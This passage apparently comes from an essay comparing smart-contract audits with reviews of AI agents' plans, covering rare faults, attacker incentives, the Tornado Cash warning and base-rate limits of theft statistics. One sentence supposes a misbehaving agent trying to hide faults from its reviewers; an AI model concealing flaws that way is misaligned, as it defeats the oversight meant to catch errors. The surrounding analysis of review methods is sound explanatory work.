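A contract may stay in place for years while skilled attackers study it, try attacks on a private copy and choose the best moment, whereas the refund script may run only once, and outsiders normally can't read it. If a fault requires a combination of values that occurs in one charge in a million, a run with 20,000 ordinary charges has about a 2 percent chance of triggering it. An attacker who can read the code and choose the values will trigger it every time. Rare faults are therefore much less dangerous in a plan that runs once on honest data. If the shop runs the same script every month and customers can influence the records, the risk becomes more like that of a contract.

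Contracts also have more time to become outdated than a shop's plans, because the shop can stop using an old plan. In *Assume it's cooked*, White reports a warning from the Ethereum Foundation that a mathematical curve behind the privacy service Tornado Cash is no longer secure. Nobody can change the service's contracts, which held about 491 million dollars at the time, so the foundation advised users to withdraw their money.

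In other ways, agents' plans are harder to review. OpenZeppelin's first Balancer audit took five weeks, while a shop may want a plan reviewed within minutes. Contract auditors can usually read the other contracts a program calls, but the shop can't see the payment service's code. Most audit clients also want the auditors to find faults, whereas a misbehaving agent might try to hide them.

The theft figures can't show whether audits work, because they leave out projects that weren't robbed. Suppose there are 1,000 audited projects and 100 unaudited ones, and attackers rob 20 of the first group and 10 of the second. Two thirds of the victims were audited, yet an audited project was only a fifth as likely to be robbed. If there were only 200 audited projects, the same 30 thefts would mean both groups were robbed at the same rate, which would suggest that audits do nothing. Gattermayer and colleagues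 give this missing information as the reason their data can't measure how effective audits are.

Even a full count of projects wouldn't settle the question. Audits could look more effective than they are if careful developers are more likely to pay for them, or less effective if audited projects hold more money and attract more attackers. A long period without a theft doesn't prove that a contract is sound either, since Balancer's pools would have counted as a success for four years before they were exploited.
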